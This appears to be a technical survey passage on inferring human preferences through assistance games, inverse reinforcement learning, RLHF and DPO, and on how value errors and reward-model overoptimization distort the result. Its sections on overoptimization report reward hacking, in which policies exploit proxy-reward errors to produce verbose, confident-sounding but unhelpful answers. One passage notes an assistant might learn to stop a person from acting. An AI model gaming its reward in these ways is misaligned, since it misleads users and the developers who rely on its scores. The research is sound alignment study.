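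In another simulation, misreading a correction led to further corrections. A person tried to lower the cup toward the table but tended to accidentally pull it toward their own body. A robot that updated every weight inferred that the person wanted the cup closer to them, moved it closer, and had to be pushed back. It needed corrections at 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 for a robot that updated only the weight of the feature that had changed most. The person made the original mistake, but a robot that misread an accurate push could cause the same cycle.

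In a study with a real robot arm, people spent less time and effort correcting the robot when it learned from their pushes than when it gave way and then returned to its original plan.

### Suggestions as evidence about the world

A user who proposes another action may know something that the assistant doesn't. Kraske and colleagues interpret such a proposal as a difference in priorities. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions*, instead assume that both sides share a known objective, so the suggestion is evidence about the hidden state of the world and not about preferences. In their example, an air traffic controller recommends a left turn to a pilot who knows of another aircraft to the left, and the pilot considers whether there is high ground ahead.

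For each possible state s, the agent models the person's suggestion by applying the Boltzmann model to its own action values, with a rationality parameter λ, so it doesn't need a separate model of the person. A simpler version assumes that the suggestion matches the agent's own policy for state s with probability τ and is otherwise a random alternative.

Value errors now distort the agent's belief about the world. Suppose an assistant gives ice on the short route a probability of 20%, and a driver who can see the road suggests the safe route. They agree that w = 2.5, and λ = 1. The short route is worth −31 if the road is icy and −6 if it is clear, while the safe route is worth −10. The driver would be very unlikely to suggest the safe route if the road were clear, so the probability of ice rises to 93%. If the planner wrongly estimates that the safe route takes 7 minutes instead of 10, the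 suggestion seems more likely on a clear road, and the probability of ice rises only to 48%.

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the method on a simulated rover that looks for valuable rocks. Without help, the rover averaged 10.1 points. It averaged 16.9 when it followed every suggestion from someone who knew which rocks were good, and 16.4 when it used those suggestions as evidence with λ = 5. The second approach needed 4.6 suggestions that disagreed with the rover's own choice, compared with 8.4 for the first.

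Asmar and Kochenderfer also tested imperfect suggesters. When the suggester started out only 75% sure about each rock, the rover averaged 13.7 by following every suggestion, 13.4 to 13.7 with the Boltzmann version, and 14.4 to 14.6 with the simpler version. The method could still beat an unassisted agent in tests where more than half of the suggestions were random. They warn that it would not withstand deliberately bad advice.

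None of these tests measured the effect of errors in the agent's own values. Unlike a real person, the suggester used the same precomputed policy as the agent and so shared the planner's mistakes. The agent's values therefore described the suggester well, except when suggestions were random.

### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger assistance game, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint of the house. The game has about 10^400 possible houses and more than 20,000 possible actions. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

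Laidlaw and colleagues first used PPO to train assistants to work with a fixed simulated person that imitated human players. The basic version learned to contribute nothing. They attribute this mainly to noise, because the shared reward depends on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and a sensible guess about an unknown house will sometimes be wrong. Early in training, the clearest signal was that placing or breaking blocks usually lost points, so the assistant stopped building.

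The assistant did slightly better when it was rewarded only for its own actions and given an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block. But rewarding only the assistant's own actions no longer matches the assistance game, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could encourage an assistant to stop the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. One network outputs a policy, a value estimate, a prediction of the block at each location in the finished house, and a prediction of the person's next action. The assistant plans with Monte Carlo tree search. It samples the person's actions from the network's predictions, averages each reward over the houses it considers possible, and uses the value estimate at the end of each simulation.

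The planner also removes one source of noise from its reward estimates. Suppose the assistant gives a block a 60% chance of being correct, for an expected reward of 0.2. After a simulated human action, this chance might become 90% or 30% with equal probability, so an estimate based on the updated chance would be 0.8 or −0.4. These average 0.2, but the planner can get 0.2 every time by using the original 60%. This is valid because the assistant chose its action without knowing the goal, so its choice gives no information about the house. The person's action does give information, so the planner must use the updated prediction to estimate the reward for that action.

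These are the results for houses that did not appear in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The large difference is consistent with the idea that noisy value signals can ruin an assistant, but the experiment didn't vary value error by itself. AssistanceZero also added search, a prediction of the person's actions and a different way of training the policy. Adding a prediction of the house to the best PPO variant reduced its share of the building from 7.2% to 2.8%, so that prediction was not enough on its own. AssistanceZero did just as well without search after training, so its advantage didn't come from extra computation when it acted. To isolate value error, researchers would have to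 add known errors to the value estimates and keep everything else the same.

The design weakens the feedback path. The network learns to predict the house from simulated episodes in which the correct answer is known, so the assistant doesn't use its own action values to interpret what the person does. A value error can still lead to a bad action, but it need not distort how the assistant interprets the person's response. The accuracy of that interpretation depends on how closely the simulated person resembles a real one.

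In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, models of people based only on reward did badly. One, trained with PPO to approximate Boltzmann choice, gave the actions of real players working alone a typical probability of about 1 in 200,000. A model that combined imitation of people with a search for reward gave them about 1 in 7. Among assistants paired with other simulated people, those trained with the purely reward-based models performed worst.

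They then tested an AssistanceZero assistant trained with the combined model on 16 people, who each built the same house alone and with different assistants. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had placed several blocks wrongly and the person broke one or two, it broke the others itself.

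## What happens when the inferred reward is optimized

The assistants in these games keep learning about the person while they act. Developers of language models usually infer a reward from human judgments first, then train the model to produce outputs that score well on it. This training searches for outputs with a high inferred reward, so it also tends to find outputs whose reward was overestimated.

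### How comparisons train a reward model

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token extends the text, so the transitions are known exactly. The reward is missing, because no formula measures how helpful an answer is. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) therefore treat aligning language models as an IRL problem in which the reward has to come from human data.

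Most of this data consists of comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt, y₁ and y₂, and picks the better one. The reward model is a network that gives each answer a score r, and it predicts the choice with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1, and training fits the network by maximum likelihood. If the scores are 3 and 1, for example, the network predicts that people will prefer the first answer 88% of the time.

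In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers then train the language model, or policy, π to maximize

average reward − κ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the model before this stage and κ sets the cost of moving away from it. The learned score is the proxy reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between this score and what the developers really want the "proxy gap".

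### Reading a comparison through regret

The usual model of how people compare short clips of behavior adds up the rewards inside each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where this goes wrong. In one clip, a car speeds toward a brick wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains more reward, but Knox and colleagues suspect most people would prefer the second.

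They propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, which measures how far its actions fell short of the best ones:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V*(s) is the value of the best action in state s, and the sum is over the steps of the clip. If each action has only one possible outcome and there is no discounting, the regret equals V*(start) minus the total reward in the clip minus V*(end). The clip of the car about to crash has high regret because its end state has a very low value.

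Regret can also distinguish rewards that the usual model can't. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. Changing this reward to +1 adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so the usual model predicts the same preferences, even though the best plan is now to avoid the goal forever.

Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had learned to play a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Given the game's true reward, the regret model predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the usual model and 0.69 for guessing. When the reward was inferred from small sets of preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal play more often than the usual model. With larger sets, both models did well.

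Estimating regret has the disadvantage of requiring V* and Q* for every proposed reward. Knox and colleagues avoid solving the task each time by choosing a set of policies in advance and treating roughly the best of them as optimal. No policy can do better than the optimum, so these value estimates can be too low but not too high. The estimated regret can be wrong in either direction because it is the difference between two estimates.

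Suppose two driving clips start at the same junction and each last 5 minutes. Clip A ends 10 minutes from the destination and clip B ends 12 minutes from it, so a person with β = 1 prefers A 88% of the time. If none of the policies uses a shortcut available at the end of A, the system might estimate that 16 minutes remain. It then predicts that the person will prefer A only 2% of the time. To fit the person's actual preferences, the inferred reward has to give clip A a bonus worth 6 minutes, perhaps by implying that the person loves the scenery in it.

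Complete answers to the same prompt avoid this problem. Knox and colleagues point out that the two models agree if outcomes are certain and both clips start in the same state and finish the task. An ordinary reward model for language therefore doesn't need value estimates to interpret a comparison, unless the quality of an answer depends on how the conversation continues.

### When the policy is its own reward model

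Direct preference methods don't train a separate reward model. They use the fact that the best policy for the RLHF objective has a simple form. It multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/κ) and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = κ × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known of these methods, puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The policy's probabilities then serve as an implicit reward. With κ = 0.1, doubling an answer's probability raises its implicit reward by about 0.07.

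The implicit reward is also a value estimate. For each token, the same algebra gives κ × log(π/π_ref) = Q − V, where both values include the future penalty for moving away from the original model. An answer's implicit reward is the sum of these differences, which resembles negative regret. The system has no separate reward that a developer could check against its values.

The comparisons also provide little information about answers that nobody rated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a prompt that has three possible answers. One person prefers the first to the second, another prefers the reverse, and nobody rates the third. If the original model gives the first two equal probability, any policy that keeps them equal minimizes the DPO loss, even one that gives them 1% each and the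 unrated answer 98%.

### Selecting on error

An error in the reward does more damage when a system selects outputs by their scores. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error are each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system writes ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

1. The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41.
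2. The largest of ten normal values is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score averages 1.54 × 1.41 ≈ 2.18.
3. Half of the variance in the scores comes from quality, so the best guess of an answer's quality is half its score.
4. The winner's true quality therefore averages 1.09.

The score is twice the value the system delivers, even though the errors across all ten answers average zero. The same selection effect causes maximization bias in a critic. With an error-free score, the system would have delivered 1.54.

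Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if quality X and error Z are independent and normal, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). They show that this is also approximately true for other error distributions if the errors stay within a narrow range.

Independent normal errors therefore only reduce the gain from selection. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has an expected inferred reward of 4.58 but an expected true quality of 2.29. Choosing from more answers still improves true quality, so these errors can't explain why it often falls when developers optimize too far.

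### How the true reward can fall

One possible cause is a heavy-tailed error, which is occasionally enormous. Suppose the reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 answers perfectly but gives the other a false bonus of 100 to 1,000 points, regardless of its quality. An answer with a false bonus always outscores one without it.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that none has a false bonus | Average quality of the winner |
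|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.01% | 0.00 |

Selection improves quality at first. With 10,000 answers, the size of the false bonus determines almost every choice, and the winner is no better than a random answer. It is also no worse, because a better answer is at least as likely to win as a worse one as long as the error is independent of quality.

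Selection does worse than choosing at random only if the error favors bad options. If quality X and error Z are jointly normal, selection does worse than random when Cov(X, Z) is below −Var(X).

Errors inherited from value estimates can easily have this form, because they shift the weights on particular features. In an earlier example, a planner that ignored ice inferred a weight of −0.5 on scenery for a driver whose true weight was 1. Suppose an assistant uses that reward in summer, when there is no ice. Across the available routes, the standard deviation is one mile for scenery and only 0.3 minutes for travel time. If the assistant picks the best of ten routes by its own score, the driver is worse off on average than with a random route, by the equivalent of 1.1 minutes. With 1,000 routes, the average loss grows to 2.3 minutes, while the assistant's score keeps rising.

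An inferred weight with the right sign causes a much smaller loss in this kind of problem. The planner that counted half the harm inferred a weight of 5 instead of 2.5. Suppose an assistant uses this weight but estimates harm correctly, and the routes vary independently in time and harm, with standard deviations of one minute and one unit. The assistant gets 98% of the possible gain, no matter how many routes it can choose from. The loss can be larger if faster routes tend to cause more harm.

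A reward model can also be right about ordinary answers and wrong about the ones that optimization produces. Suppose people compare answers of 100 to 300 words, judge every pair correctly, and tend to prefer the longer answers, so the reward model adds a point for every 100 words. In reality, quality rises by a point per 100 words up to 400 words and then falls at the same rate. An optimized policy that writes 1,000 words scores 10 points for length, but the true figure is −2.

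Wang and colleagues write that strong optimization pushes a policy toward outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. According to Lambert's course slides on RLHF, the training reward then typically keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and decline. The answers often become verbose and confident-sounding without becoming more helpful.

### Experiments with a gold reward model

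The main experiments on overoptimization are about reward model error in general. They use comparisons of finished answers, which can be interpreted without a planner or critic, and the errors come from limited data, limited model size and unfamiliar answers. Of the researchers covered here, only Knox and colleagues inferred a reward using separate estimates of future value. They did not vary the accuracy of those estimates or measure what happens as optimization increases. The experiments on direct methods don't isolate value error either, because they treat reward and value as the same quantity.

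Measuring overoptimization with people would require a huge number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

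They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. For picking the best of n answers, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The gain in gold reward followed two simple curves:

Best of n: R = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a describes the initial gain and b the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if the peak is at n = 1,000 answers, the gain returns to zero at about 50 billion.

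Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The researchers expected unfamiliar answers to be the main reason for the decline, since independent normal noise would only have reduced the slope. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They also treated the gold model as the truth, so the experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want.

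Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in direct preference methods. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Performance again rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the original model increased. When the penalty for this divergence was weak, the models performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

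The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with one of the methods, IPO. Among models of the same size, how accurately the implicit reward predicted preferences had no clear relationship with summary quality. A developer who stopped training when this accuracy peaked could therefore easily stop at the wrong time.

Model size doesn't always help. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists the benefits of larger reward models, but also a finding that more capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards more.

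### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. The expected gain over the original policy is then at most

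σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the limit on the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A larger p means that comparisons made for one prompt are more useful for others. The proof combines two limits:

1. The original policy knows nothing about the rewards. Improving on it by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²), so a budget of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K).
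2. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to the current prompt. The data say nothing about any other answer, so its expected reward is just the average.
3. The best of N normal values is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Allowing for prompts with no relevant rated answer adds 1 to 2pM, which gives the second limit.

With σ = 1, p = 0.001 and 100,000 comparisons, the second limit is 3.26. Ten times as many comparisons raise it only to 3.90, so the optimization budget K should grow slowly too. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K roughly in line with log(pM), because a smaller budget misses possible gains and a larger one risks overoptimization. With ten times the data, K can increase by about 2.3, which for best-of-n sampling means about ten times as many candidate answers.

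They also prove that some data sets and proxies achieve nearly this much. For large budgets and data sets, their lower bound has log(p√M) in place of log(pM), which makes it smaller by a factor of about √2 when p is fixed. The proxy in this proof is the expected gold reward given the data. Optimizing that proxy further never lowers the expected gold reward, so the theorem explains why the gain levels off but not why it falls.

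In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold labels. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached.

The formula a + b√(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks with noiseless labels and about 95–96% with noisy ones. Reweighting the answers by their scores instead of picking the best one gave similar results. A straight line in M explained only about half the variation.

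These fits don't settle the shape of the curve. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, so many slowly growing curves look alike. For the smallest proxy, log M fit about as well as √(log M), though √(log M) predicted better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest data set covered only two prompts. Part of the gain may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

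The theorem describes a simplified version of real reward models. In the model, the data give no information about an answer that nobody compared, but in the experiment every test answer was new and the proxies still improved the results. Real networks generalize between similar answers, and p represents this only roughly. It is also unclear how a developer would measure p. The advice is therefore more useful for deciding how much to change K when the data set grows than for choosing its initial value. The fits concern the height of the peak and don't test whether the best K grows with log(pM).

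### Judges that reason before choosing

A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers and writes which is better, sometimes after reasoning about them. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether training with a more accurate judge produces a model that writes better. Their gold judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on votes on Reddit stories. They used its labels on pairs of stories to train smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smaller judges then compared new stories from a policy as it trained with DPO.

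At every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. The average advantage was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67% on the usual scale. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peaks, by an average of 130 points compared with 60.

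Accuracy was a poor guide to policy quality even among versions of the same judge. A reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate partway through its training produced a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate. The fixed test uses stories written by people, but during policy training the judge reads stories that the policy has learned to write for it, so its mistakes can be quite different.

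This doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse, because the two types of judge were also trained differently. The gold judge answered immediately and came from the same model family, so it may have shared some of the immediate judges' preferences. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the policy trained by an immediate judge in 42 of them, which is inconclusive. A policy could also get high ratings despite writing repetitively. In one setting, 94% of the stories from an immediate judge's best policy opened with the same line.

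### Limits on KL divergence

The simplest protection is to keep the policy close to the original model, where the reward model is more reliable. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, a KL penalty had a similar effect to stopping training early. It gave a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence but no measurable improvement in gold reward. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

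A tight limit can also prevent real gains. Raychev and colleagues trained policies with five values of κ, the penalty strength. The weakest penalty, 0.002, led to a peak gold rating of 1,122, compared with 357 for the strongest, 0.1. The policies had probably not yet reached the point where further optimization does harm, so the penalty may still be needed in longer runs. Rafailov and colleagues found that tighter limits also made the implicit reward depend more on answer length.

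A limit on KL divergence chosen for one optimization method may not suit another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward. A limit on the average divergence can also miss rare but serious changes. Suppose that on one prompt in 1,000 a policy always gives a harmful answer that the original model would have given with probability e^−20, or about one in 500 million. The KL divergence on that prompt is 20, which adds only 0.02 to the average.

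Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes, so that the reward model is trained on the policy's new answers. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same optimization into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b × d × log k to the final gold reward. The new comparisons reduce the decline caused by answers unlike the training data, but they don't affect the shrinkage from independent noise.

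### Ensembles and pessimism

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. Averaging their scores reduces the errors that differ between models but not the ones they share. In the best-of-ten example, using one model gives a quality of 1.09. Using five models with independent errors would give 1.40. If half of each model's error variance is shared, five models would give 1.22, and even an unlimited number would give only 1.26.

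Pessimism means giving a lower score to answers whose quality is uncertain, for example by using the lowest score in the ensemble. This works well against rare false bonuses. If two models each independently give a false bonus to one answer in 1,000, only one answer in a million gets a false bonus from both. Taking the lower score then raises the average quality of the top-scoring answer out of 1,000 from 1.19 to about 3.24. If both models make the same mistakes, it stays at 1.19. Pessimism can also reject an excellent answer because it is unusual, much as clipped double Q-learning undervalues actions whose values are hard to estimate.

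Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles and pessimism reduced overoptimization. In one, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. In another, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved that optimizing the maximum-likelihood reward can fail where optimizing a pessimistic version succeeds, provided the comparisons cover enough of the relevant answers.

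These methods are less promising for errors that come from the planner. If a developer infers five reward functions from different samples of the driver's trips, but uses the planner that counts half the harm each time, all five will have a weight close to 5. Averaging them won't correct the weight, and a pessimistic rule will have almost no disagreement to penalize. The ensemble would also need different planners, and it would help only if their errors differed.

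## Inference methods that allow for value error

Besides using ensembles, researchers have changed how the inference uses action values. Some methods carry uncertainty about the values through to the inferred reward, some correct for small biases, and some plan for a person who won't always follow the best plan.

### Averaging over uncertain values

Bajgar and colleagues published their method for inferring Q-values before rewards, Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), in August 2026. It works as follows:

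1. A neural network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for their Q-value. It also outputs a few numbers that determine how closely this value moves with others.
2. QVIRL averages the Boltzmann choice probability over the possible values.
3. It uses the Bellman equation to turn the distribution over values into a distribution over rewards.
4. Training makes the recorded choices more probable, with a penalty for moving the rewards away from a prior distribution.

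The average in step 2 has no exact formula, so QVIRL uses an approximation. For two actions whose value gap has a variance of v, the model behaves as if the gap were exactly its mean and the person's rationality were

effective β = β / √(1 + 3β²v/π²)

When v = 1, a person with β = 5 has an effective β of 1.7. If the mean gap is 1, the predicted chance of picking the better action falls from 99.3% to 85%. A surprising choice then counts for less, because the log probability of picking the worse action rises from −5.0 to −1.9. The effective β can't exceed 1.8 when v = 1, however reliable the person is.

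Only uncertainty about the gap between two actions' Q-values lowers β. Suppose each Q-value has a standard deviation of 10. If the two are independent, the gap has a variance of 200, and a β of 1 drops to 0.13. If their correlation is 0.99, the variance is 2 and β drops only to 0.79. Modeling the correlations therefore prevents QVIRL from discarding evidence because of uncertainty that both actions share.

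In QVIRL, v describes what the recorded choices leave unknown about the person's values. Applying the same formula to a planner's sampling noise would correct very little if the developer only averaged over the noise. In the earlier example of attenuation, noise made a person with β = 1 appear to have β = 0.46. Averaging over the noise around each raw estimate raises this only to about 0.48, because large estimates are partly due to noise. Shrinking each estimated gap by half first, because only half the variance in the estimates comes from true gaps, and then averaging over the remaining uncertainty recovers a β of about 1. This requires knowing how much true gaps vary, which QVIRL gets from its prior over rewards.

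### What a single value estimate leaves out

Earlier Bayesian methods involved a trade-off between accuracy and speed. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced ValueWalk, which also works back from Q-values to rewards. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method that can represent a distribution of any shape but is slow on large problems.

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced a faster method, AVRIL. One network estimates a mean and variance for each reward, and another gives a single estimate of each Q-value. A penalty keeps the rewards and Q-values roughly consistent with the Bellman equation. Since many sets of Q-values could explain the same choices, tying the rewards to one set makes the reward estimates look too certain.

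Bajgar and colleagues show that AVRIL can badly underestimate the uncertainty in the reward. On a 3-by-3 grid, its standard deviation for the reward was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, when it should have been between 40 and 64. A stronger consistency penalty removed nearly all of the uncertainty, and a weaker one left the prior almost unchanged.

They then compared the methods on 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds, with 25 recorded choices in each. A well-calibrated 90% interval should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. They also measured how well a policy based on the average inferred reward performed, on a scale where random behavior scores 0 and the best policy scores 100:

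| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Policy score |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

QVIRL therefore comes close to the slow method. But in this experiment the learner knew the environment's dynamics, the demonstrators' β and the distribution that generated the rewards. The experiment tests how well QVIRL approximates the right answer when its assumptions hold, so it provides little evidence about cases where the planner has a wrong model of the world.

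The uncertainty was less useful for making cautious decisions. The researchers also chose policies by their average score under the worst 10% of plausible rewards. For QVIRL, this changed the worst-case score only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, and lowered the true score from 70.8 to 66.9. The researchers suggest that QVIRL describes extreme possibilities less accurately than average ones.

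QVIRL also played two Atari games from pixels about as well as IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method, scoring 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders to IQ-Learn's 20.0 and 740. It predicted the experts' choices in new games much better, with a log-likelihood of −2.1 in Pong compared with −12.4. Part of that advantage probably comes from averaging its predictions over possible values. The other methods' predictions used single values, and confident mistakes lower the log-likelihood more than tentative ones.

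A system that tracks its uncertainty can also use it to request more informative demonstrations. In the gridworlds, the learner chose the starting points for up to 30 further demonstrations. QVIRL learned almost as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten demonstrations. In Lunar Lander, QVIRL did much better when it chose the starting points than when they were random.

QVIRL still needs someone to set β, the assumed level of rationality. In tests with deliberately wrong settings, assuming slightly too little rationality did less harm than assuming too much. With very few demonstrations, assuming slightly too little worked better than using the correct value.

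Averaging each choice separately also causes a problem when the data contain many similar choices. Suppose the prior for a value gap has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a person with β = 1 picks the first option 73% of the time. With unlimited data, the gap must be 1, with no uncertainty left. But QVIRL's training objective is lowest at a mean of about 1.1 and a variance of about 0.77, because a wider distribution with a larger mean predicts the same 73% and is closer to the prior. The calibration test, with only 25 choices per grid, would hardly reveal this.

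### Working back from values to rewards

If the current Q-value has error e and the value of the next state has error e′, the recovered reward is wrong by e − γe′, averaged over possible next states.

With γ = 0.99, an error shared by every value almost cancels, as it does in the Bellman error. Here the cancellation helps, because it leaves the inferred reward almost unchanged. If e and e′ are instead independent, each with a standard deviation of σ, the reward error has a standard deviation of √(1 + γ²) × σ, or about 1.4σ.

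Small errors in Q-values can seriously distort the recovered rewards because each value adds up many rewards. Someone who receives a reward of 1 at every step has Q-values of about 100. Independent noise of just 1% in those values gives each recovered reward an error of about 1.4, which is larger than the reward itself.

Correlation between the errors in successive values also reduces this problem. A correlation of 0.99 lowers the reward error from 1.4σ to 0.14σ. QVIRL includes these correlations when it calculates the uncertainty in the reward. Restricting the reward to a few features also helps, because fitting their weights averages the noise over many steps.

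The errors in successive rewards are linked. If the value of a junction is too high by 1, the reward for the step into it is too low by 0.99 and the reward for the step out is too high by 1. After discounting, the two errors cancel on any trip through the junction. The inferred reward can therefore fit the original trips perfectly while assigning credit to the wrong steps. In a new environment where trips start at the junction, only the error in the step out remains.

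QVIRL also approximates the value of the next state, which is the maximum of several uncertain Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues approximate this maximum with a normal distribution, while a simpler version just uses the action with the highest mean. If two independent, normally distributed values both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their maximum averages 0.56, but the simpler version uses 0 and so makes the previous reward too high by 0.56γ. The 0.56 is the correct average here, provided that the distribution accurately describes the learner's uncertainty, whereas in a critic it was a bias that came from treating noise as value.

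In continuous environments, QVIRL also replaces the average over next states with the one state that followed in the data. Suppose a road has a 2% chance of a crash worth −100, and ignore discounting. The recovered reward is 2 too low for a trip without a crash and 98 too high for a trip with one. These errors average out over many similar trips, but a small data set may contain no crashes, in which case the driver would seem to dislike the road itself.

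### Making the estimate insensitive to small errors

Using a distribution over values doesn't correct a bias that the distribution leaves out. If econometricians have data that reveal a small bias, they can remove most of its effect with an orthogonal moment. This is an equation that holds on average at the true preferences and barely changes when the values in it are slightly wrong.

Some quantities are already insensitive to small estimation errors. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out one in the softmax model, the average log probability of a person's choices. The true probabilities maximize this average, and a smooth function is flat at its maximum, so small errors in the estimated probabilities barely lower it. If a driver takes the safe route 73% of the time, an estimate of 78% lowers the average by only 0.007.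 Doubling the error to 10 points lowers it by 0.031, more than four times as much.

Most value estimates need an added correction to make them insensitive. Suppose a model predicts ice from many weather variables. Regularization makes it predict a 10% chance on average when the truth is 20%, so the planner again counts half the harm. Sensors have also recorded when the road was actually icy. The correction works as follows:

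1. Fit the model on one part of the records. Multiplying its 10% by a harm of 10 gives an expected harm of 1.
2. On days that the model hasn't seen, subtract its prediction from what happened, counting ice as 1 and no ice as 0. Multiply the difference by 10.
3. Weight these days so that their weather matches the days on which the driver traveled, and take the average.
4. Add the result to the original estimate.

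With perfect weights, the correction is 10 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 1, which brings the expected harm to its true value of 2. If the weights are 20% too low, the correction is 0.8 and the expected harm comes to 1.8. The remaining error of 0.2 is the original error multiplied by the error in the weights, so halving both of those errors would cut the remaining error to a quarter. Even with the imperfect weights, the inferred weight on harm falls from 5 to 2.8, close to the true value of 2.5.

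Semenova derives corrections of this kind for a manager who decides in each period whether to replace a bus engine. One correction multiplies the difference between the actual and predicted next mileage by the effect of mileage on future value. Another multiplies the difference between the manager's actual choices and their estimated probabilities by a factor that should be zero at the true costs, because a small change to an optimal policy doesn't change its value. The paper's formula for this factor has an extra term that makes it nonzero at the true costs, which appears to be a mistake.

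Adusumilli and Eckardt apply the idea to a simple critic. The critic predicts discounted features as a weighted sum of chosen functions of the state and action, and fitting it requires solving one small set of linear equations. If the chosen functions cannot represent the true values, the error can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error possible with them, or 20 times when γ = 0.95. To correct the inferred preferences, the researchers measure the critic's remaining Bellman errors and multiply them by the sensitivity of the preferences to the critic.

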